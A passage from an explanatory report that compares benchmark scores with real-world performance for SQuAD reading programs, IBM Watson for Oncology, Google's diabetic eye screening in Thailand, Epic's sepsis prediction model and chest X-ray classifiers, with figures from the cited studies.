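| New passages | Average program | BERT | Trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

BERT's scores held up about as well as people's on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, but on text from Reddit and Amazon it lost about four times as many points as people did. Badly written questions or ambiguous passages can't fully explain these large drops, because they would have lowered people's scores too.

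An average can hide odd failures by individual programs. XLNet, a successor to BERT, had the same F1 on SQuAD as the trained people, 95.1%. It did well on the new Wikipedia questions but lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on the New York Times questions. A variant with almost the same SQuAD score did not have this problem, so a buyer could not have predicted the difference from their SQuAD scores.

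#### Little sign of adaptive overfitting

Of the three gaps between test scores, the distribution gap accounted for almost all of the loss on Reddit and Amazon. Adaptive overfitting would also have lowered scores on the new Wikipedia questions, and the most recent programs would have lost the most.

The best programs did lose slightly more than the older ones. XLNet lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, while BiDAF, an older program, lost only 0.7. The new questions may have been slightly less clear, which would lower the score more for a reader who was getting nearly everything right. This explanation is more likely than adaptive overfitting, because the trained people also lost 2.7 points and had not spent years tuning themselves to the test. Miller and colleagues also found that scores on the new questions kept rising steadily with scores on the old ones, instead of levelling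 off.

Models that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on the other passages, just as better ImageNet classifiers had done better on new photographs. Each extra point of F1 on SQuAD came with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon reviews. BiDAF scored 21 points lower on the reviews than on SQuAD, and the better of the two versions of XLNet scored nine points lower. Research aimed at SQuAD had therefore produced models that read product reviews better, although their SQuAD scores greatly overstated how well they did it.

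#### What made the other passages harder

Nobody has fully explained why models scored so much lower on Reddit posts and reviews. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new questions had different types of answer, had more complicated grammar, or needed more outside knowledge. About 20% of the Reddit questions needed outside knowledge to connect the question to the passage, compared with 8% of the SQuAD questions. But adjusting for each of these differences explained only a small part of the drop at most.

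Training on several question-answering datasets helped some programs but gave many others little or no benefit. The best program trained this way, Delphi, did better on the Reddit and Amazon tests than any program trained only on SQuAD, but every program still scored well below the trained people. More data alone was evidently not enough, as researchers studying ImageNet models also found.

A later article on Microsoft's research site repeated the claim that R-NET had reached human parity on SQuAD, but added that such programs did less well on documents from specialised fields. A company that wants to answer questions about its own contracts or manuals would be using that kind of document.

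### The wider case against superhuman claims

By 2021 the best program on Stanford's leaderboard was 8.3 points ahead of people in exact match on SQuAD 1.1, and another was 4.1 points ahead on SQuAD 2.0. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that leads like these don't justify calling the programs superhuman. They criticise SQuAD for basing its human score on how well one arbitrary worker's answers matched those of two others, and suspect that low pay made people's answers worse.

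They also object that leaderboards favour tasks a computer can mark. SQuAD restricts answers to spans because spans are easy to score. This restriction excludes questions such as why a character did something or what would have happened if she hadn't. A program can therefore reach the human score on SQuAD while being much worse than people at other kinds of reading.

Programs can also score higher when test questions overlap with training questions. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a study of WebQuestions, a test in which programs answer from memory without a passage. One program's exact match score was 76% on questions that had also appeared in its training data, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had. SQuAD is less affected because each article was used only for training or only for testing, and because the program is given a passage that contains the answer.

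Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that their criticisms don't show that people are better than the programs. On SQuAD, the trained readers' score is a reasonable basis for comparison. Their F1 of 95.1% is close to the 95.7% of the best program in 2021. The best programs did become about as good as careful people at answering short questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but in 2019 or later, not in January 2018.

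### BERT in search engines

BERT is a neural network that Google first trained to fill in missing words in a large collection of text, which needed no human labels. Google then trained it further on particular tasks such as SQuAD. Its F1 of 93.2% on SQuAD in October 2018 was a record. Google began using BERT in its search engine the next year, and AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, reports that Microsoft's search engine used it too.

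The method that greatly improved scores on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions also helped with the searches of millions of people, who type about every subject and don't write like Wikipedia. This is good evidence that SQuAD was measuring something useful. Someone who dismissed the 2018 results as mere pattern matching might have missed how soon the technology would be valuable.

But the use of BERT in search doesn't show that its SQuAD score was a good guide to its accuracy there. A search engine can use a language model to judge which pages fit a query, but it then offers a list, so a user can try the second page if the first is wrong. Search therefore tolerates errors much better than a system that gives a patient a single answer to a medical question, which was one of the uses Luo Si had suggested.

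According to Alizila, Alibaba had for several years used the underlying methods to answer customers' questions during its annual shopping festival. Microsoft said it was using similar models in its Bing search engine. Neither announcement gave an error rate for these products. The evidence that SQuAD scores overstated accuracy therefore comes from new tests, and nobody has published a count of mistakes in a deployed product to compare with them.

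### SQuAD and current language models

SQuAD's leaderboard is little help in judging today's language models. In May 2024 the top SQuAD 2.0 entry still dated from June 2021, and none of the leading entries was a chatbot. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which ChatGPT did about 20% worse than the best specialised programs on SQuAD 2.0. ChatGPT had no special training for the test, and much more capable models have since replaced that version, so the result is very weak evidence about the models of 2026.

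The scoring is also poorly suited to chatbots. If a chatbot answers the Tesla question with "Tesla was sent back because he had no residence permit", the answer is correct but shares only two words with the reference. Its exact match is zero and its F1 is 2 × 2 / (10 + 4), or 29%. A 2018 program that copied the right span would get 100% on both measures.

Current chatbots can reply that a passage doesn't contain the answer, which the programs of January 2018 couldn't do. Testing how reliably they do this, and whether distracting sentences or informal writing still cause errors, would require new passages and a way to grade answers by their meaning. The old tests have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on their questions and answers.

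## IBM Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer system beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon began applying the technology to cancer. One project, at a hospital in Houston, cost $62 million, and doctors never used it to treat patients. A separate product, Watson for Oncology, went on sale around the world. Its supporters cited studies in which its advice matched doctors' advice, sometimes in more than 90% of cases, but those studies could not show whether patients did any better. IBM sold its health business in 2022.

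### What the quiz tested

According to Science-Based Medicine, Watson's opponents, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, were two of the most successful players in the history of *Jeopardy!* A clue on the show describes a person, place or thing, often indirectly, and the first contestant to buzz in gets to name it. Watson had to interpret the clue, search a large store of text for possible answers, and determine within seconds whether the best one was worth the risk of answering.

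Watson won Jeopardy! by answering clues whose correct answers had been written in advance. A cancer patient, by contrast, may have several reasonable treatments, or none with good evidence behind it. The doctor may wait years to learn whether the chosen treatment worked, and never learns what another would have done. The relevant facts are also scattered through the patient's medical record. The quiz win showed that Watson was very good at factual questions, but it did not test whether Watson could find the relevant facts in a record or choose a treatment without a known right answer.

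### The Oncology Expert Advisor at MD Anderson

The Houston project was the Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson Cancer Center, part of the University of Texas, signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The system was supposed to combine patients' records with medical research, so that doctors elsewhere could give the same level of care as MD Anderson's specialists. In *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), MD Anderson announced that its own doctors would soon use the system, starting with leukaemia.

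In late 2016, university auditors put the project's cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The technology magazine CIO reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and most of the rest to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without the approval of the university's board. The hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times and paid its contractors whether or not they had finished the work originally agreed.

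The project first targeted myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease of the blood and bone marrow. The team added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. An IBM manager told the Wall Street Journal that the focus had shifted because the project was still in an "evaluation phase", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*.

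In 2016, MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system. The team had tested the adviser on the old records, and nobody updated it to read the new ones. Even the old records had been hard for it to read, because doctors write in abbreviations and shorthand and make mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the medical news site STAT that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Her comment appeared in a 2017 investigation that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

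IBM stopped supporting the pilot system in September 2016. By then, IBM and the university had agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use and could not be used to treat patients.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, although people often cite the audit as proof that Watson gave bad advice. The auditors wrote that their report was not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. IBM made the same point in a statement to Engadget (2017), and added that the audit reported 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions. "Accuracy" here presumably means agreement with the hospital's experts, since there was no other standard to compare against.

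The 90% figure may well be right. Like the model that won the Netflix Prize, the adviser could have scored well and still gone unused. A test on records from the old system could not have shown that the hospital would switch to a new one.

### How Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with a different hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, under an agreement also made in 2012. IBM began selling the product about two years later, charging hospitals $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

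A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The program listed treatments in three colours: green for recommended, orange or yellow for consideration, and red for not recommended. It also showed research articles supporting its advice.

IBM's marketing suggested that Watson reached its conclusions by reading vast amounts of medical literature. STAT's investigation found that the recommendations came entirely from training by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, and that the program searched the literature only for supporting material. That material did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although the supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread there.

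A STAT reporter watched three of the hospital's specialists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson to advise on bladder cancer. They had to decide what it should recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that not every decision had a trial to support it, but they still had to give each option a colour.

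Watson for Oncology was trained on a small number of cases. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) quoted internal IBM slides from July 2017 that covered eight cancers. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer. The cases were "synthetic", meaning the doctors had made up the patients.

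Memorial Sloan Kettering defended this choice. It said the developers had started with real past cases, but that old records don't reflect the newest treatments, and that invented cases let them include a wider range of options. That is reasonable, because a program trained on ten-year-old treatments would give outdated advice. But the hospital's account conflicted with what IBM was telling customers. In 2018 a senior IBM executive was still saying that Watson had taken in data on all of the hospital's past patients and their results.

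With either kind of case, the program learned which treatment the doctors preferred rather than which patients lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this an "unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience was the next best thing to a randomised trial. He may be right about his colleagues' judgement, but a program that copies a specialist perfectly can be no better than that specialist.

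### Scoring Watson by agreement with doctors

Researchers can check a program that reads scans against a biopsy or a later diagnosis, but a treatment recommendation has no such answer key. They therefore scored Watson for Oncology mainly by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice agreed with the doctors' choice:

concordance = (patients whose doctors chose a treatment that Watson accepts) / (all patients in the study)

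The result depends heavily on what "accepts" means. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined results from studies at hospitals in China, India and South Korea. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown of how Watson rated the treatment the doctors chose.

| Watson's rating of the doctors' choice | Share of 1,738 patients |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 55.2% |
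| For consideration | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 9.6% |
| Not among Watson's options | 6.3% |

Concordance is 84% if the first two rows both count, and 55% if only the first does. Many studies counted both. Suppose a patient has five possible treatments and Watson rates three of them green or orange. A doctor who picked a treatment at random would then agree with Watson 60% of the time.

Results also varied widely between hospitals and cancers.

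| Hospital and type of cancer | Patients | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 93% |
| Shanghai, bowel | 250 | 91% |
| Beijing, advanced lung | 165 | 73% |
| Qingdao, stomach | 235 | 54% |
| Denmark, type not stated | not published | about 33% |

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports the Indian figure, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports the Shanghai one. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) report the Beijing result in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, and Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) report the Qingdao result in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*. The Danish hospital decided not to buy the system because of its own test, which it described to STAT.

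### Different drugs, guidelines and budgets

Much of the disagreement came from differences between countries. In Qingdao, 55 of the 235 patients received SOX, a two-drug combination that follows Japanese practice but wasn't on Watson's list of treatments. Tian and colleagues calculate that adding it would have raised the number of matching cases from 128 to 183, and concordance from 54.5% to 77.9%.

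*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) covers lung cancer at a hospital in Changsha. Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' in 65.8% of cases. According to Zhou and colleagues, the figure would have been 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors use in place of Western ones.

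Cost also mattered. South Korean researchers reported that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. In China, patients who might have benefited from trastuzumab often had to start with chemotherapy because they couldn't afford the drug. The Danish oncologists objected that Watson relied too much on American studies and too little on large European ones.

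Sometimes the doctors had more information about the patient than Watson did. One man in the Changsha study had active tuberculosis as well as lung cancer. Watson recommended the standard treatment, which might have let the tuberculosis spread and kill him, so his doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

A hospital could raise concordance by adding its own treatments to Watson, as Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok did for stomach cancer. The hospital's doctors saw little point in this. Nan Chen, who managed the programme, said they didn't need Watson to recommend treatments they had just added to it.

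Chen thought the adapted system was far more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. That concordance rate can't be used to judge Chen's claim, because doctors who relied on Watson for their decisions would agree with it whether its advice was good or bad.

### Why agreement can't show that patients did better

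If Watson's advice matched the doctors' choice for every patient, it would change no one's treatment and so would not help anyone live longer, though it might save the doctors time. Watson can improve treatment only in cases where it disagrees with the doctors, and a concordance study counts all of those cases against Watson, regardless of who was right.

In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired each treatment that doctors gave patients at Bumrungrad in 2017 and 2018 with one that Watson recommended. A panel of the hospital's cancer specialists then judged the pairs that differed, without knowing which treatment had come from Watson.

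| Result | Pairs of treatments |
|---|---|
| Identical, so the panel did not review them | 166 |
| Different, but both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

In the 66 pairs where the panel accepted only one of the two treatments, it accepted the doctors' in 47 and Watson's in 19. A concordance study would have scored all 66 pairs the same way, regardless of which treatment was acceptable.

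The panel judged treatments by whether they fitted the hospital's own practice, which probably favoured the doctors. IBM paid for the study and several IBM employees helped write it, so there was also an interest in favouring Watson. Nobody reviewed the pairs in which the two treatments were identical, so any mistake that Watson and the doctors shared would have gone unnoticed. The 28 pairs in which neither treatment was acceptable may partly reflect new drugs that had become available by the time the panel met in 2019.

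Tian and colleagues also found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. This is weaker evidence for Watson than it appears, because the researchers entered the patients' details afterwards, so Watson had no influence on their treatment. The patients whose treatment didn't match were also somewhat sicker to begin with. Their cancer had reached the most advanced stage of spread to the lymph nodes in 52% of cases, compared with 38% for the other group. The difference in survival remained after the researchers adjusted for the overall stage of the cancer, but doctors often depart from standard treatment for reasons that this adjustment doesn't include.

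A better test is to give doctors Watson's advice and see how their decisions change. Suwanvecho and colleagues describe one study in which specialists used Watson for difficult breast cancer cases. The specialists changed 5% of their decisions, and the share that followed treatment guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This is the most encouraging result for the product, although following guidelines is itself a proxy for how patients fare.

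### The internal documents of 2017

In July 2018 STAT reported on two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given to colleagues a year earlier. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had found. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

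Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case was part of a system test and that no real patient had received the advice. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, went further, stating that no patients were harmed. That may be true, but it can't be established from the slides, which were not a study of patient outcomes.

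Norden also wrote that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings ...", and that a rigorous study would be a serious business risk while IBM was already selling the product. In 2017 he had publicly defended the lack of a trial, telling STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is weak. The benefit of a parachute is obvious because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, whereas doctors using Watson usually already had a treatment in mind.

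Customers disagreed about the product. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. Another Jupiter doctor told Gizmodo, in an interview IBM had arranged, that it sometimes served as an extra opinion when colleagues couldn't agree. In India, S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals valued its speed because his panel of 20 doctors had time to discuss only one case in six.

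IBM replied that STAT's report was not "an accurate or timely representation". It said that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and had received 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. It also said that 230 hospitals used its products, which had "supported care" for more than 84,000 patients. According to the full statement in Morris's article, both totals also included IBM's genomics products. The totals measure adoption, not the quality of the advice, which Norden had criticized.

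### The sale of Watson Health

IBM was still funding research on Watson for Oncology in 2021, when Suwanvecho and colleagues called for studies of patients' long-term health. In 2022 IBM sold the Watson Health business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The announcement of the sale listed several products, including a drug reference service and medical imaging software, but not Watson for Oncology. Merative has continued to sell data and software to health-care organisations.

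## Medical image readers and hospital risk scores in clinics

In 2016 researchers at Google reported that a program could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs about as accurately as specialists. When nurses in Thailand later tried a version of it, the program gave no reading for more than a fifth of their photographs. In 2021 researchers in Michigan found that a sepsis warning score installed at hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of the cases at their own hospital. Later results for both tools were better. The evidence on medical programs like these is stronger than the evidence on Watson for Oncology, and includes a randomised trial of software that helps radiologists read mammograms.

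### How to score a medical test

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how a Google team trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs of retinas. The main test used 8,788 new photographs. Eight eye specialists graded each one, and the majority's verdict counted as correct. By that standard, 7.8% of the photographs showed disease serious enough to refer the patient.

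At the setting meant for screening, the program caught 97.5% of true cases (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of non-cases (its specificity).

A patient who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it also depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

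Out of 1,000 photographs like those in the test, 78 would show serious disease, and the program would flag 76 of them. It would also flag 61 of the other 922. Almost half of the 137 flagged photographs would therefore be false positives (a positive predictive value of 55%), even though sensitivity and specificity are both above 93%.

The program gives each photograph a number from 0 to 1, which is compared with a threshold to reach a decision, as in face recognition. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Google program's AUC was 0.991.

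### Photographs the test left out

The researchers had started with 9,946 usable files and removed 1,158 that the specialists judged not fully gradable, meaning too poor to read with confidence. In a harder test on all 9,946, the program had to flag unreadable photographs as well as diseased ones, and its specificity fell to 84.0%.

A clinic can't exclude patients in this way. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, 80 of whom have serious disease. The program rejects the photographs of 200 people, and the clinic refers them all to a specialist. Assume that disease is as common among these 200 as among the rest, and that the program does as well on the other photographs as it did in Google's test.

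| | Photograph accepted | Photograph rejected | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Referred, with serious disease | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| Referred, without it | 49 | 184 | 233 |
| Share of referrals that were needed | 56% | 8% | 25% |

The program reads the accepted photographs as accurately as before, but three-quarters of the people the clinic refers did not need a referral. Specificity for everyone who came to the clinic is 75%, not 93.4%.

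The same problem affected the next test, on old photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and half of those doctors work in Bangkok. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the program with the doctors, nurses and technicians who normally graded the pictures. Of 29,943 photographs, the researchers left out 4,595 that the program, the local grader or both had judged ungradable.

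On the 25,326 gradable photographs, the program's sensitivity was 96.8%, against 73.4% for the local graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% against 98.0%. The program did well in this external validation, a test on data from places or times that played no part in building the model.

The researchers said the results might be too good because of the missing photographs and because, when the program and the local grader agreed, their answer usually counted as correct without anyone checking it. Specialists reviewed 5% of these cases and found some shared mistakes. After the researchers adjusted for these mistakes, the program's sensitivity fell to 86.2%, which meant it missed about one case in seven instead of one in 30. The graders' sensitivity fell to 61.1%, still far below the program's.

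### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's researchers then watched nurses use the program with patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes their visits to eleven clinics, where they observed eye screenings and interviewed staff. Before the program, nurses usually emailed batches of photographs to a specialist and waited one to two weeks for results. The program could give an answer while the patient was still there.

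MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs without giving a result. The developers had set it to reject poor pictures rather than risk a wrong answer, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing pictures that they could see showed no disease.

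Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. The program also ran on remote computers, so the clinic had to upload each photograph over its internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. but that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

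Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says the team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records and decide whether a referral was necessary. This spared some patients a journey, but it required some of the specialist work that the program was meant to save.

The visits also revealed benefits. Some nurses hoped to use the program's results to back up their own judgement, which doctors tended to dismiss. Nothing in the study suggests that the program misread the photographs it accepted. The failures were in lighting, connections and the handling of rejected pictures, although people often cite the Thai clinics as a case of an accurate model turning out to be inaccurate.

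The accuracy results came from a separate study that Google and its Thai partners ran alongside the visits. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program gave results immediately, and a retina specialist reviewed every photograph as a safety check.

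| Detecting disease that threatens sight | Program | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The program did at least as well as the specialists on live patients, which is much better evidence than the 2016 result. But the study left out anyone whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. A health service planning specialist appointments would need that figure more than the 94.7%.

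Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, add that the study didn't show whether more patients went to their appointments or whether the program freed any staff time. Patients who learn the same day that they need treatment still have to find someone to provide it.

### Other eye-screening programs

Many programs are now on sale, and their results vary widely. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a trade magazine, describes two large comparisons. In the first, researchers ran seven programs on 311,604 photographs from US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. The second tested eight programs on about 200,000 visits to England's screening service. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, but their false alarm rates on people with no visible disease ranged from 4% to 61%.

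The review also describes a randomised trial in which young people with diabetes got either an AI eye test during their ordinary appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Even a program somewhat less accurate than a specialist could find more disease, because most referred patients never saw the specialist.

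### Epic's sepsis score at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three people who die in a US hospital have it. Early antibiotics can save lives, so Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, built a model to warn staff. About every 15 minutes, the model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient from their records. In Epic's own tests, it had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

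In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (6.6%). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUC was only 0.63. The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% when alerts were set at a score of 6 or more, which was within the range Epic recommended.

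The positive predictive value follows from these figures:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%

In a hospital with 10,000 stays, about 660 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 218 of them and miss the other two-thirds. It would also flag about 1,590 patients who never developed sepsis, so staff would have to check roughly eight flagged patients to find one who had it. People soon learn to ignore an alarm like this. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

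### Doctors' orders as a shortcut

Part of the difference between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

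A model trained this way can learn a shortcut. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the order is a strong clue, and the model can raise its score without detecting anything the doctor hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital by removing the later scores in stages.

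| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that and before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Some of this drop may have occurred simply because a hospital has less information about a patient early in the stay. But a warning is most useful before the doctor has acted, and at Michigan the model was almost useless at that stage.

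### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the 2021 study did not account for the tuning each hospital should do before using the model. It told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan's threshold suited a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. Changing the threshold would not change the model's AUC of 0.63, which measures performance across all thresholds.

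Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's better argument, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The figure comes from the study, which counted 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Saving even a few of them would matter, but the model sent alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, so staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays for each of these patients.

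There is also some evidence that the warnings helped. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. The study was a randomised trial in one emergency department, where the system alerted pharmacists as well as doctors. A mediocre score can apparently be useful if a hospital assigns someone to act on it, although this result may not hold elsewhere.

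Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and Epic switched to the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. They set the threshold at each health system so the model caught 60% of cases.

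| Range over the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version performed better at every site. It also relied much less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 even when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors reacted. But most alerts were still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many or far too few alerts.

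As with the ungradable photographs, the model could not reliably assess some patients. It is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. A hospital using the model would get no useful warning for those patients, and the 60% sensitivity doesn't count them.

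In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Boston-area hospitals, without showing the scores to staff. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Easy cases also raised the AUC. In about 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department.

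Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether fewer patients died. According to the 2026 commentary, TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins University, reduced deaths from sepsis in a study at several hospitals, and a major reason was probably that nurses and intensive care doctors had helped design it. However, the two systems differ in many other ways.

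### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Programs that read chest X-rays have learned shortcuts that have nothing to do with the patient's illness. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones.

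The hospital was such a good clue that a program could ignore the lungs, rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and have an AUC of about 0.86. A network trained to recognise the source of an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time. It could pick up on differences in scanners and image settings, and on the small metal markers that hospital staff place to show left and right on the image.

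A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same sources. On X-rays from a third source, Indiana University, its AUC fell to 0.815. To check the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, the model scored higher on X-rays from the original two sources but not on those from Indiana, because the gain came from recognising the hospital.

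Adding data from a second hospital therefore made the test score more misleading here, although varied data had helped with photographs and speech. Variety helps less when knowing where an example came from also helps predict the answer.

In response to the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers hurriedly built hundreds of models from whatever images were available. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed them in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from 2020, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and concluded that none of the 62 models was ready for use with patients.

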